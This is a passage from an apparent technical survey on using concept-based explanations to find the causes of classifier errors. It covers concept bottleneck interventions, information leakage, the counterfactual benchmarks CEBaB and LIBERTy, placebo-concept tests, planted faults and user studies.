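One error can involve both a misread concept and an inappropriate weight on that concept. Deleting the snow term would also have corrected the prediction for the photograph on sand, without fixing the misreading. The test attributes the error to the misreading because it leaves the weights unchanged, so after a successful correction a developer should still ask whether the concept ought to affect the label.

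When the label is still wrong after every concept has been corrected, the cause may also be a concept missing from the list. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* that about 29% of labels in a set of skin images were still wrong after they had corrected every concept. In a synthetic dataset with half the relevant concepts hidden, the remaining error was about 13%. If two images have identical concept values but different true labels, no choice of weights can get both right, and the list needs another concept.

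Correcting every concept reduced the error on the bird photographs to zero, but the "true" concepts nearly determine the species. This is because researchers usually give all birds of a species the same concept labels, by majority vote. Shin and colleagues describe black terns, most of which have black underparts, though some have white. A model trained on the majority labels may classify a white-bellied tern correctly only if it misreads the underparts as black. Correcting that concept to match the photograph could then make the model misclassify the bird.

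When a body part is hidden, the concepts that describe it should not be marked absent. In photographs where the model had predicted every concept correctly, setting the concepts that annotators could not see to zero raised the error more than sevenfold.

### Choosing which concept to check

Checking 112 attributes takes a long time, so Shin and colleagues compared ways of choosing where to start. One of their scores is the expected change in target prediction:

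sᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) · D(ŷ with cᵢ = 0 ‖ ŷ) + ĉᵢ · D(ŷ with cᵢ = 1 ‖ ŷ)

Here ĉᵢ is the predicted probability of concept i, and ŷ is the current list of class probabilities. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The score is the average distance the output moves when the concept is set to absent and then to present, weighted by the predicted probability of each value. Computing it doesn't require the concept's true value.

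For the husky on sand, the scores are 0.149 for snow, 0.040 for collar and 0.006 for ears, so an expert would check snow first and find the error. But if the model had predicted snow with probability 0.99 instead of 0.8, the score for snow would fall to 0.010 and collar would rank first at 0.032. Correcting snow would change the output more than before, but its score would be lower because the model gives that correction a probability of only 0.01. The score therefore helps experts find uncertain concepts that matter, but it tends to miss confident mistakes.

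This method gave the best results on the skin images among those that don't require knowing the true concepts. On the bird images, checking the concepts the model was least sure of halved the error after 12 corrections, whereas choosing concepts at random took 43.

If the correct label is known, we can also work backwards from it to find concept values that would produce it. *Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Dominici, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to propose these values. In the paper's example, a knee has bone spurs and a narrow joint space, and the model predicts grade 2 arthritis. Removing the bone spurs doesn't change the grade, but for grade 1 the model proposes a joint space of normal width. A doctor can then check the joint space on the X-ray. The proposal isn't evidence that the model misread the joint space, because a model whose error came from a wrong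 weight would also produce a proposal.

### Grouping errors by their concepts

In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) use the expected change to find error slices, which are groups of inputs that share a property and on which the model does worse than usual. For each true class, they average every concept's expected change over the validation images that a bottleneck model misclassified, and keep the concepts with the highest averages. They then cluster these images by the model's scores for the chosen concepts, favouring clusters whose members share both true and predicted concept values. They describe each cluster by the concepts that most affect whether an image belongs to it.

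They tested the method on four datasets with known slices, such as land birds photographed over water. For the cluster that best matches each slice, the table shows the share of the cluster's ten most typical images that belong to the slice and the share of all its images that do. The bottleneck models in these tests learned the concepts first, then the labels.

| Dataset | Top ten, CB-SLICE | Top ten, best rival | Whole cluster, CB-SLICE | Whole cluster, best rival |
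| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Land and water birds | 78% | 72% | 70% | 25% |
| Faces | 92% | 63% | 66% | 51% |
| Cats and dogs | 82% | 83% | 76% | 69% |
| Sums of two digits | 95% | 50% | 90% | 56% |

The clusters are much purer than those of the rival methods, though Konforti and colleagues think part of the advantage comes from sorting only errors. The concept lists also included the properties behind the known slices, such as the background, and a developer might not have thought to list these. The method explains only bottleneck models. Developers can train one to study their data, but its errors may differ from those of the network they actually use.

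The clusters contained both kinds of fault. In one, the model misread a handwritten 3 on the right as a 2 and gave the sum as 5 instead of 6. The researchers had coloured 90% of the pairs of 1s red, and in another cluster the model read both digits of the uncoloured pairs correctly but got the sum wrong. This second cluster contradicts the paper's starting premise that systematic errors must come from mispredicted concepts, but finding both faults makes the method more useful. Fixing the first fault requires more varied 3s, and fixing the second requires more uncoloured pairs of 1s.

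In the bird dataset, the model misclassified one cluster of land birds over water. It had also wrongly predicted "medium size" for these birds, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset were water birds. The background would have been the obvious explanation, but the model classified about 80% of land birds over water correctly.

### How large should a concept be?

*DDxBasis* (Huang, McKay and Durr, 2026) corrects much larger units. Its medical image classifier learns 144 visual patterns, which the paper calls concepts, without human labels or predefined names. It then pools them into four to six axes, each contrasting two groups of diagnoses. Each class score is exactly the sum of the evidence from all the axes and a constant for that class.

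For each image, they found the axis that counted most against the true diagnosis, replaced its evidence with the average for that diagnosis in the training data, and recomputed the label. They corrected individual concepts the same way, starting with the worst. The table gives balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies) on validation images.

| Images | No correction | One concept | One axis | 24 concepts | Concepts needed to match one axis |
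| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skin lesions | 82.3% | 85.1% | 94.8% | 96.9% | 12 |
| Stained blood cells | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 24 |
| Unstained white blood cells | 75.3% | 78.0% | 83.2% | 83.8% | 24 |
| Bone-marrow cells | 83.9% | 85.6% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 12 |

Replacing a larger unit should correct more errors. An axis pools an average of 24 concepts in the skin and bone-marrow models, which have six axes each, and 36 in the other two models, which have four. Replacing a single axis containing all 144 concepts would probably correct nearly every error without explaining any of them. The replacement evidence also comes from the true diagnosis rather than from the image, so it partly supplies the answer. Huang and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound.

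Their test with a planted fault is better evidence for larger units. They drew a green dot on 90% of the melanomas in the skin training set and on 5% of the other lesions. The model learned to use the dot, but no single concept contributed as much as 10% of the dot's effect, and it took 12 concepts to account for 80%. One end of a single axis accounted for 83% of the effect. On test images where the dot appeared on other diagnoses instead, removing that axis raised accuracy from 58.1% to 78.0%. Someone ranking the 144 concepts separately would have seen a dozen small effects and might have missed the dot.

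An axis can also be too broad. One axis determined the outcome in 133 of the 134 cases in which the skin model mistook a mole for a melanoma. But that axis contrasts moles and melanomas, as a group, with other kinds of growth, so its name doesn't explain why the model confused the two. The most useful unit is probably the smallest one that contains the whole fault and that a person can still check in the image.

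The same question arises for concepts with human labels. Koh and colleagues grouped related bird attributes, so that an expert gives the wing colour once instead of answering yes or no for every colour. Shin and colleagues halved the error by correcting either 7 of 28 such groups or 12 single attributes. Correcting groups took fewer questions but replaced more than twice as many values, because each group contains four attributes on average.

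### When a score carries more than its concept

Correcting a concept's score shows whether that concept caused the error only if the score carries no other information. Suppose a model gives "collar" a score of 0.1 for wolves and 0.3 for huskies without collars. Both scores mean "no collar", but the second half of the model can use the difference to tell the animals apart. Setting the score to its true value, zero, erases this signal. If the label then changes, a developer will wrongly conclude that the model's mistake about the collar caused the error.

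This is called leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes leaked information about other concepts from leaked information about the label. The second kind is present when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The label Y is then easier to predict from the concept's score Ĉ than from its true value C.

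*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. The labels no longer describe the images, so a model that predicts through its concepts should do no better than chance, which is 10% with ten classes. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, but a label-free model, which doesn't need human concept annotations, leaked strongly. Another test is to enter wrong concept values on purpose. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) argues that a model that bypasses its concepts should respond less to both correct and incorrect values.

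Leakage can improve accuracy when the concept list is incomplete, as it usually is. Espinosa Zarlenga trained bird models with only 22 concepts. A model without leakage reached 47.6% accuracy, while one with 500 additional unnamed units reached 73.3%. The leaky model still responded well to corrections because its training penalized errors made when all the concepts had their true values. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for each species also matched those of the model without leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that some leakage is benign. This is convincing for accuracy, but leakage makes diagnosis harder because the cause of an error may lie in one of the 500 unnamed units.

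Correcting only some of the concepts, as a diagnosis that corrects one concept at a time does, remains risky. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained bird models with the same penalty, using 50 concepts plus unnamed units, and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 slightly improved the predictions on average, but in 91.2% of the orders, the model did worse at some point than with no corrections. One likely reason is that the model learns to compensate for its usual concept errors, and correcting one of them leaves the compensation in place.

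Verghese and colleagues added a second penalty for any single correction that makes the prediction worse. This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and cut the average worst harm by 92.6%, with almost no change in accuracy. The harm was already small on average, though it may be large for individual photographs.

Other remedies limit the extra information that the scores can carry. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 leaves little room for hidden information but makes the model less accurate before any corrections. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises excess information during training, and accuracy rises steadily with each group of concepts corrected. Training the second half of the model on true concept values also helps, because that half doesn't learn to use hidden information in the scores. In experiments by Koh and colleagues, models trained this way benefited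 most from corrections. A knee model trained with too little weight on matching the concept labels got slightly worse when the researchers entered the true concept values.

A correction can also change related concepts by design, which saves an expert from correcting "black wings" and "dark wings" separately. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) passes each correction on to correlated concepts. *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (Xu, Weng and colleagues, 2025) learns a network of links between concepts, which improved results by 1% to 2% on average across eight datasets. When the aim is to find the cause of an error, however, it is better not to pass corrections on at first, so that the effects of concepts such as snow and glare stay separate.

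## Testing whether the named concept is the real cause

Most of the methods described so far will name a concept whether or not it is the right one. Plausibility is a poor check, because a developer who is told that snow made a model mistake a husky for a wolf will probably believe it, even if the model relied on the pale light. Researchers instead need to measure faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what drives the model's output. This requires a reference answer that does not come from the method they are testing.

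One way to get a reference answer is to plant a fault, as Abid and colleagues did in their 20 animal classifiers, so that the experimenters know which concept should rank first. Another is to collect matched pairs of inputs that differ in one concept, run the model on both, and treat the difference between the outputs as the concept's true effect. Unlike a planted fault, which gives one answer for the whole model, a matched pair gives an answer for a single input and works for whatever the model learned.

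Anyone who has good matched pairs for an error can use them to identify the concept that caused it. Benchmarks built from such pairs are therefore mainly useful for testing methods that will later be used without them.

### Restaurant reviews with one thing changed

Abraham and colleagues built their benchmark, CEBaB, from 2,299 OpenTable restaurant reviews. Crowdworkers rewrote each review to meet a goal, such as making the service good or removing mention of noise, while keeping everything else the same. The rewrites brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Five crowdworkers labelled the food, service, ambiance and noise in each text as positive, negative or not mentioned, and five gave it an overall star rating. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the goal.

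The pairs are good but not perfect, because many of the edits changed much of the review. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (an entirely different text), edit sizes clustered around 0.28 and 0.77. Two reviews with the same labels for food, ambiance and noise can still differ in length or tone, and a classifier may respond to those differences.

The benchmark's error measure compares the effect an explanation predicts with the effect observed on the pair:

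error = average over all pairs of Dist( f(x′) − f(x), E(x, c′) )

f(x) is the model's list of probabilities for one to five stars on the original review, f(x′) is the list for the edited review, and E(x, c′) is the explanation method's estimate of the difference between them. The method uses the original review but not the edited one. Dist is one of three ways to compare the actual and estimated differences: the L2 distance is the straight-line distance between them, the cosine distance compares only their directions, and the norm difference compares only their sizes.

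Suppose that making the waiter friendly moves 0.5 of the probability from three stars to four. A method that predicts a move of 0.3 in the same direction has an L2 error of 0.28, a cosine error of zero and a norm error of 0.28. A method that predicts a move of 0.5 in the opposite direction has an L2 error of 1.41 and a cosine error of 2, the maximum, but a norm error of zero. A low norm error alone is therefore not evidence that a method estimates a concept's effect correctly.

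Abraham and colleagues compared six published methods with a simple matching baseline. To estimate how better service would change the model's output for a review, the baseline finds another real review with good service and the same labels for everything else, then takes the difference between the model's outputs for the two reviews. On BERT, a language model they had trained to predict star ratings, no method beat this baseline when the direction and size of effects were scored together. Only two methods matched the best score on any of the study's three distance measures. One repeatedly removes from the activations whatever a linear separator can use to detect the concept, and the other fits a simple regression from concept labels to the model's output. Concept vectors did worse than the baseline, as did ConceptSHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the concepts.

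The published methods did poorly, but the comparison was uneven. The baseline's inputs included the change being tested, such as service going from bad to good, and predicted labels for all four concepts. The concept-vector method had neither input, so it gave the same answer whether the edit made the service good or removed all mention of it. The method also returns a slope, whose size depends on the length of the vector, and the benchmark scored that slope as if it were a change in probability. The result shows that these methods are bad at predicting the size of an effect, but it is weaker evidence that they rank concepts badly.

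### Training a second model to predict the effects

Later methods did much better on the same reviews. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) train a copy of the classifier on pairs of reviews, each an original and its edited version. The copy is trained to match the classifier's output on the original review, and to match its output on the edited review when given the original plus a marker that means "food becomes negative". After training, the copy can estimate the effect of a change on a new review that nobody has edited.

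For BERT, the lowest L2 error of any earlier method was 0.74. The proxy's error was 0.45 when trained on 19,684 pairs involving human edits, and 0.63 when trained on pairs of separate reviews whose labels differed in only one concept. The extra data alone did not produce the improvement, since the regression method's error barely changed (0.73) when Wu and colleagues gave it the human edits too. Rewriting each review with the language model GPT-3 worked nearly as well as the proxies when the prompt included human edits as examples.

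Some of the gain from human edits may come from learning how crowdworkers edit, because the same workers could contribute to both the training and test sets. The 0.63 result is a better guide for developers who have concept labels but can't pay for thousands of rewrites.

The proxies also predicted star ratings about as well as the original classifiers, and they explained their own outputs more accurately than they explained the originals' outputs. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest deploying the proxy in place of the classifier. That could make future errors easier to explain, but it does not help explain an error the original classifier has already made, because the proxy may not make the same error.

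### Texts written from a known causal model

In CEBaB, the reference answer depends on how people edit the texts. Toker and colleagues tried to remove this dependence in LIBERTy by writing down the process that generates each text. In their hiring dataset, for example, equations with random noise set an applicant's gender, education, work experience and other properties. GPT-4o then writes a personal statement from these values, using a set template and a persona with interests and motives.

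To make the matched text, the researchers change one concept and keep the noise, the template and the persona fixed. For example, if they change the applicant's gender, they use the equations to recalculate education and work experience, and GPT-4o writes a new statement from the new values. The reference is therefore a total effect, which includes the consequences of the change for other concepts. They set GPT-4o to always choose its most likely next word so that chance differences in wording do not affect the comparison.

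The other two datasets are interviews, from which a model predicts whether a nurse will experience violence at work, and forum posts, from which it predicts a disease. The texts average more than 300 words, and each dataset has at least eight concepts. Toker and colleagues tested explanations of five models. They had trained three of them on the task, and used the other two, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, without further training.

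The nurse interviews show why the reference has to come from the model rather than the world. In the equations, changing a nurse's gender shifts the predicted risk by 1.27, measured as the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all classes. The shift was 1.31 for Qwen 2.5, which had trained on these texts, but only 0.23 for Llama. An explanation that gave gender a large role would therefore be wrong about Llama, even though it fits the data.

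### Accuracy and order

Toker and colleagues also introduced a measure called order-faithfulness. For one text, it takes two possible concept changes and checks whether the explanation puts their effects in the right order:

order-faithfulness = share of comparisons in which sign(effect₁ − effect₂) = sign(estimate₁ − estimate₂)

They make this comparison separately for each class, then average over texts and pairs of changes. A perfect method scores 1, and a method that orders effects at random scores about 0.5. The measure uses only the order of the effects, so it is fair to methods whose scores have no natural unit. It is also closer to the goal of diagnosis, which is to find the concept with the largest effect.

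The two kinds of measure can disagree. Suppose removing the snow from a photograph would raise the probability of "husky" by 0.30, removing the forest would raise it by 0.28, and removing the glare would raise it by 0.05.

| | Snow | Forest | Glare | Mean error | Pairs in the right order | Concept named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True effect | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.05 | – | – | snow |
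| Explainer A | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.143 | 3 of 3 | snow |
| Explainer B | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.013 | 2 of 3 | forest |

Explainer B names the wrong concept, even though its estimates are about ten times as accurate as those of Explainer A, which underestimates every effect but names the right concept. B's mistake is minor here, because the forest's true effect is only 0.02 smaller than the snow's. A developer who knew only that B had named the wrong concept would judge it too harshly, so a test should also report how much smaller the named concept's true effect is than the largest one.

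These were the average scores in LIBERTy. The error is the mean of the three distances used in CEBaB, so lower is better.

| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching by the activations of a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching by predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching by predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching by general-purpose sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
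| Matching by the activations of a network not trained on the task | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept from the activations (LEACE) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Toker and colleagues tested LEACE only on the disease posts and only on models whose activations they could access, so LEACE's average covers fewer cases. On those posts, rewriting did even worse, with an order-faithfulness of 0.36.

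The best method scored 0.88 for DeBERTa, a fairly small network trained on the task, but only 0.70 for GPT-4o. One likely reason is that the network used for matching was the same general type as DeBERTa and had learned the same task, so both networks represented the same texts as similar. Developers may not be able to train a matching network that similar to a large commercial model.

The score measures how often a method puts two concepts in the right order, not how often it names the right cause. With eight concepts, a method names the true cause only if it ranks it above each of the other seven. If each comparison had an independent 74% chance of being correct, a method scoring 0.74 would do this only 12% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because the comparisons are not independent and a concept with a very large effect is easier to place. A method can also score high on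 a case it diagnoses wrongly. If it swaps the top two of eight concepts and orders every other pair correctly, it scores 0.96.

Toker and colleagues also list the three most important concepts over a whole dataset for three combinations of model and task. The best of the matching methods put the right concept first in two combinations. In the third, GPT-4o on job applications, it put education first instead of work experience. Rewriting put the right concept first in only one combination, and every method missed at least one of the true top three concepts in at least one combination. Average effects over a dataset should be easier to rank correctly than effects for a single text.

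### Why the two benchmarks disagree about rewriting

Gat and colleagues found that rewriting by a language model beat every matching method on CEBaB, but it does little better than guessing on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues argue that rewrites can score well on CEBaB by imitating human edits. Crowdworkers and language models both make small edits to an existing text, so a model's rewrite resembles the human reference without necessarily reflecting the consequences of the change.

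This is a fair criticism of CEBaB, but a similar one applies to LIBERTy, because each benchmark favours the method that most resembles how its pairs were made. LIBERTy's matching methods choose among texts that the same equations and GPT-4o prompts produced, an advantage they would not have on ordinary text. The rewriter has to predict how a change in gender would alter this applicant's education, which depends on equations and noise it has no access to.

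Which benchmark a developer should use depends on whether they want to measure the direct or the total effect. For the direct effect of gender on a hiring model, the right reference is a careful edit that changes the applicant's gender and leaves their education alone. LIBERTy's low score for rewriting is not a serious objection to using such an edit for the direct effect, but it does matter for the total effect.

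Neither benchmark's average is limited to texts that the model got wrong. Errors may well be harder to explain, since they often involve unusual inputs with no close match. Both benchmarks also contain only text, so they provide little evidence about how well the image methods in earlier sections would do.

### Do the concepts account for the output?

Some researchers test explanations without matched pairs, by checking whether the named concepts are enough to reconstruct what the model computed. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026), Kumar and Ahuja applied this test to seven methods that discover their own concepts instead of starting from a list. For each class, they multiplied the strength of each concept in the image by the importance the explanation gave it, added up the results and compared the total with the model's actual score.

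The researchers first checked whether the tests themselves worked. The model's final-layer weights make a perfect explanation, so a good test should give them a perfect score, and worse scores as random numbers replace them. Two earlier tests failed this check. One still gave a perfect score when the concepts' importances were random, because it never used them. The other trained a small network to turn concepts back into activations. Its predictions matched the model's top class on 9% of images for the perfect explanation and on 98% for a completely random one, because the small network could learn to predict the class even from meaningless concepts.

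On a task with about 100 kinds of object, none of the seven methods reproduced the model's output well. Kumar and Ahuja measured the share of probability that each reconstruction put on the wrong classes. It ranged from 19.5% for sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a small number of active features, to 93.2% for the worst method. One method, ICE, chose the same top class as the model for 98.9% of images but still misplaced 63% of the probability. For a model that estimates people's ages, the best reconstruction was off by 3.67 years on average.

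These results are a good reason to distrust a claim that a few discovered concepts explain everything a model does, but they are less relevant to finding the cause of one error. In the husky formula from section one, an explanation that listed only "snow, −3.0" would identify the right cause, even though it would reconstruct the log-odds badly because it omits the ears and the collar. The test also covers only a network's last layer, and the explanation that scores perfectly is a set of weights that nobody can interpret.

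Kumar and Ahuja also reject the common test of deleting the most important concepts and measuring how much the model's performance falls, because deletions can have the side effects described in earlier sections. This is a strong argument against crude deletions, such as grey patches, but a much weaker one against CEBaB's edits, which are ordinary reviews that people wrote and other people checked.

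### When the real cause is not on the list

An explanation can only name concepts that somebody has listed, and an unlisted concept can distort the estimated effects of the listed ones. *MCCE* (Gao and Chen, 2024) describes this problem for methods that estimate effects by fitting a linear formula to a model's outputs on unedited data.

Suppose snow lowers the log-odds of "husky" by 1.0 and glare lowers them by 2.0, but snow is on the list of concepts and glare is not. Glare appears in 80% of the snowy photographs and 10% of the others. A formula that includes snow but not glare will estimate the effect of snow as −1.0 − 2.0 × (0.8 − 0.1) = −2.4, more than twice the true value. Snow may then outrank a listed concept that has a larger effect. Collecting more photographs of the same kind will not help, because the estimate will only get closer to −2.4. Editing the snow out of a photograph while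 leaving the glare avoids the problem, which is a good reason to prefer edits to fitted formulas when both are possible.

Gao and Chen tested this on CEBaB by hiding some of its four concepts. For BERT, the regression method's L2 error was 1.10 with one concept hidden and 1.29 with two hidden. Their own method adds variables computed from the model's activations to stand in for whatever the concept list lacks. Its errors were 0.99 and 1.02, close to those of a causal proxy model, and it did not need edited reviews for training.

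However, the improvement probably comes from better predictions of the model's output, not from removing the distortion. Gao and Chen construct the extra variables to be orthogonal to the listed concepts, meaning that the two sets share no linear pattern. In an ordinary least-squares fit, adding such variables leaves the coefficients of the listed concepts unchanged, so snow would keep its −2.4. Gao and Chen estimate effects by subtracting the model's real output from the formula's prediction after the change, so a formula that predicts better also gets a lower error. The extra variables therefore help estimate how the output will move, but they do not correct the ranking of the listed concepts.

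### Adding a concept that should do nothing

Researchers can test explanations by adding a concept that should have no influence to the list of candidate concepts and checking how much influence the method attributes to it. The added concept acts like the placebo in a drug trial, which is given to some patients to find out how much improvement occurs without the drug.

Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, tried this with networks that compute their output from a list of concepts, much like concept bottleneck models. One network flew a simulated aircraft behind another, using the concepts "lead pursuit", "lag pursuit", "climb" and "dive". To measure how much each concept mattered, they took similar situations that differed in one concept, such as climbing instead of diving. They swapped the network's internal concept values from one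 situation into the other, one concept or pair of concepts at a time, and recorded how far the controls moved. Swapping a concept that is absent from both situations should have almost no effect.

A placebo concept added to the network accounted for 98.2% of the measured effect. The network still flew as well as before and identified the real concepts with 95.7% and 99.4% accuracy, so neither of the usual checks would have revealed the problem. The network had apparently used the placebo's slot to carry other information, an extreme case of the leakage described in the previous section.

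Rountree and colleagues then trained the network with extra penalties for any effect of an absent concept and for contributions of present concepts that did not add up to the right action. The placebo's share of the effect fell to 28.2%, which is a large improvement, but a placebo concept should have no effect. In a larger version of the network, also trained with the penalties, the share was 36.2%.

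They also report that, in a standard concept bottleneck model for birds, concepts labelled absent accounted for 58.4% of the effect. Only about seven of the 112 concepts are present in a typical photograph, so the 58.4% is spread over about 105 absent ones. An average present concept had about ten times the effect of an average absent one. The high total is therefore less of a problem for diagnosis than it seems, because any one absent concept is unlikely to have the largest effect.

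Placebos could also help with a single error. A developer could add concepts built from random images, or refill patches of the photograph that contain nothing of interest, and check whether the top-ranked concept has a larger effect than the placebos do. With too few placebos, this check is too easy to pass. If none of the 170 concepts on a list had a real effect, the largest measured effect among them would still exceed those of all 19 placebos about nine times out of ten, because it is the largest of so many. A fair test compares the top-ranked concept's effect with the largest effect from an equally long list of placebos, and repeats the comparison with many such lists.

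### What planted faults prove

Matched pairs are scarce for images, so most of the evidence for image methods comes from tests in which experimenters plant a fault in the training data. These tests are useful because the experimenters know what the fault is and can train a control model without it. A method that misses a strong planted fault is unlikely to find a weaker natural one.

Passing a test with a planted fault is less informative than failing one. The planted fault is usually strong, it is the only fault, and its concept is already on the list of candidates. A natural fault may have none of these properties. Suppose a model makes 100 errors. In 40 of them a single listed concept is the main cause, in 30 two concepts act together, and in 30 the cause is not on the list. A method that identifies 95% of single, listed causes will be right about 38 of the errors. It will probably name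 a concept for the other 62 as well, and nothing in its output will distinguish those answers from the 38 correct ones.

Earlier sections described such failures. For example, Zablocki and colleagues' method split the red-and-metal rule in two, and Abid and colleagues' search returned farm animals when "building" was not on the list. The elephant classifier in section two also showed that a planted fault may not have caused every error on which a method is scored.

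Experimenters could make these tests harder with little extra work. They could plant faults of several strengths and report the success rate for each, plant two faults in the same model, and leave the true concept off the list in some trials to see how often the method indicates that no listed concept fits. Of these changes, Abid and colleagues tried only varying the strength and shortening the list.

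The most useful change would be to combine planted faults with matched pairs. If experimenters plant a concept they can add or remove exactly, such as the coloured patches that Penzel and Denzler pasted onto photographs of moles, they can run the model on every misclassified image with and without it. They would then know which errors the fault caused, and could count a diagnosis as correct only for those errors. This works best for objects and marks on top of an image. Experimenters can't change the side-on view in an X-ray or the skin tone in a photograph as cleanly, and natural faults involving such features are among those developers most need to find.

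## Whether people find model faults with these explanations

Suppose a method correctly reports that removing the snow would change a husky's label from "wolf" to "husky". A developer could still overlook "snow" in a list of ten concepts. They could notice it but mistake the fault for a problem with pale backgrounds. They could also describe the fault correctly but assume that the model fails on every husky in snow, when it fails only on distant ones. A faithful explanation helps with debugging only if people avoid all three mistakes, and comparing explanations with reference answers can't show whether they do.

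### Plausible explanations and useful ones

Many studies ask people only whether an explanation seems reasonable, which they can judge without finding any faults in the model. *LLEXICORP* (2025) uses concepts to explain image classifiers to end users. When participants in its study accepted both a concept's visual pattern and its location in the image, they called the explanation useful 89% of the time. In *DEXTER* (2025), 100 crowdworkers judged how well generated pictures matched what a classifier attended to. In *ExCritique* (2026), 16 practitioners judged the quality of explanations, once with an interactive tool and once with a spreadsheet.

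The same limit applies to the medical explanations of Abid and colleagues. A dermatologist judged them plausible, but that does not show that they were true or that they would help a developer find the fault sooner.

A false explanation can even sound more plausible than the true one. If a model estimates bone age from the hospital's tag on a hand X-ray, the true explanation sounds absurd, while a false one about the wrist bones sounds sensible.

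People's agreement with a model is also a poor measure of whether they understand its faults. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology a concept bottleneck model whose concepts they could correct. The model was right on seven of the ten images. Participants agreed with its diagnosis in 82% of the 88 cases where they changed no concept, and with its original diagnosis in 66% of the 32 cases where they changed at least one. Furby and colleagues conclude that corrections help people match their trust to the model's accuracy. However, participants probably corrected concepts mainly when they already doubted the diagnosis. Those who made corrections were right about as often as the others (78.6% and 78.0% of the time).

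These corrections also helped the model less than Koh and colleagues' automatic corrections from recorded labels. The doctors' changes generally made the concept values more accurate, but only 14 of the 93 changed the predicted diagnosis, and the model's accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell. In a second study, 104 lay people played blackjack with advice from a model. Seeing the model's concepts, such as the total of their cards, improved their choices, but being able to correct those concepts did not significantly improve them further.

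### Looking for a fault without a hint

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, directly tested whether explanations help people find a model's faults. They imagined an engineer who receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays by relying on a hospital's tag, but who doesn't know that it uses the tag. To recreate this situation, they trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In each faulty model's training data, they gave the images of one class either a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

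They confirmed each fault by adding the signal to images that the model had placed in other classes. In a faulty model, this moved more than 85% of those images into the class tied to the signal, compared with fewer than 10% in a normal model.

The explanations were heat maps, the class-level concept scores of Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, and rankings of the training images that most influenced a prediction. The researchers measured the similarity between pairs of heat maps, where 1 means identical. The ranges below cover four heat-map methods and all three kinds of image.

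| Measure | Maps compared | Better if | Tag | Blur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known signal | Faulty model's map of an image with the signal, and an ideal map that marks only the signal | high | 0.47–0.88 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Cause for concern | Faulty and normal models' maps of an image without the signal | low | 0.32–0.75 | 0.22–0.71 |
| False alarm | Faulty and normal models' maps of an image with the signal | low | 0.45–0.73 | 0.33–0.73 |

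The cause-for-concern measure models the situation of an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at untagged images. If both models produce similar maps for those images, she will see no sign of a problem in them. Three of the four methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42 for the tag, so their maps differed between the two models. But an engineer with only one model has no normal copy to compare it with, and two normal models trained from different random starting points might differ just as much.

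False alarms are a more serious problem for heat maps. On the dog photographs, the simplest method's maps scored 0.71 for similarity to the ideal "tag only" map when the model relied on the tag, and 0.76 when it did not. Someone who saw the tag highlighted could not tell from that whether the model used it. Erasing the tag and running the model again avoids this mistake.

Concept scores produced fewer false alarms. They revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers included those signals in the list of concepts, but they did not reveal the blur even when it was listed. When the signal was not listed, the scores for the other concepts, which for the hand X-rays were six parts of the hand and wrist, did not differ significantly between faulty and normal models. A comparison of so few concepts could have missed a real difference, but the result gives developers little reason to expect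 those scores to warn them of an unlisted signal.

Adebayo and colleagues tried to find the concepts automatically, using a method that cuts images into segments and treats these as candidate concepts. The method isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tested and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

They then recruited 200 people to decide whether to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. About half had trained a machine learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with machine learning. The researchers randomly chose which participants to tell about possible spurious signals. Participants saw one of the three kinds of explanation or, in the control condition, only the model's predictions. The table gives their median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

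| Explanation | No hint, normal model | No hint, faulty model | Hint, normal model | Hint, faulty model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The concept scores were the only explanation that led people to reject the faulty model, and only when people had the hint and the signal was visible. Participants who had the hint but no explanation rated the faulty model above the normal one.

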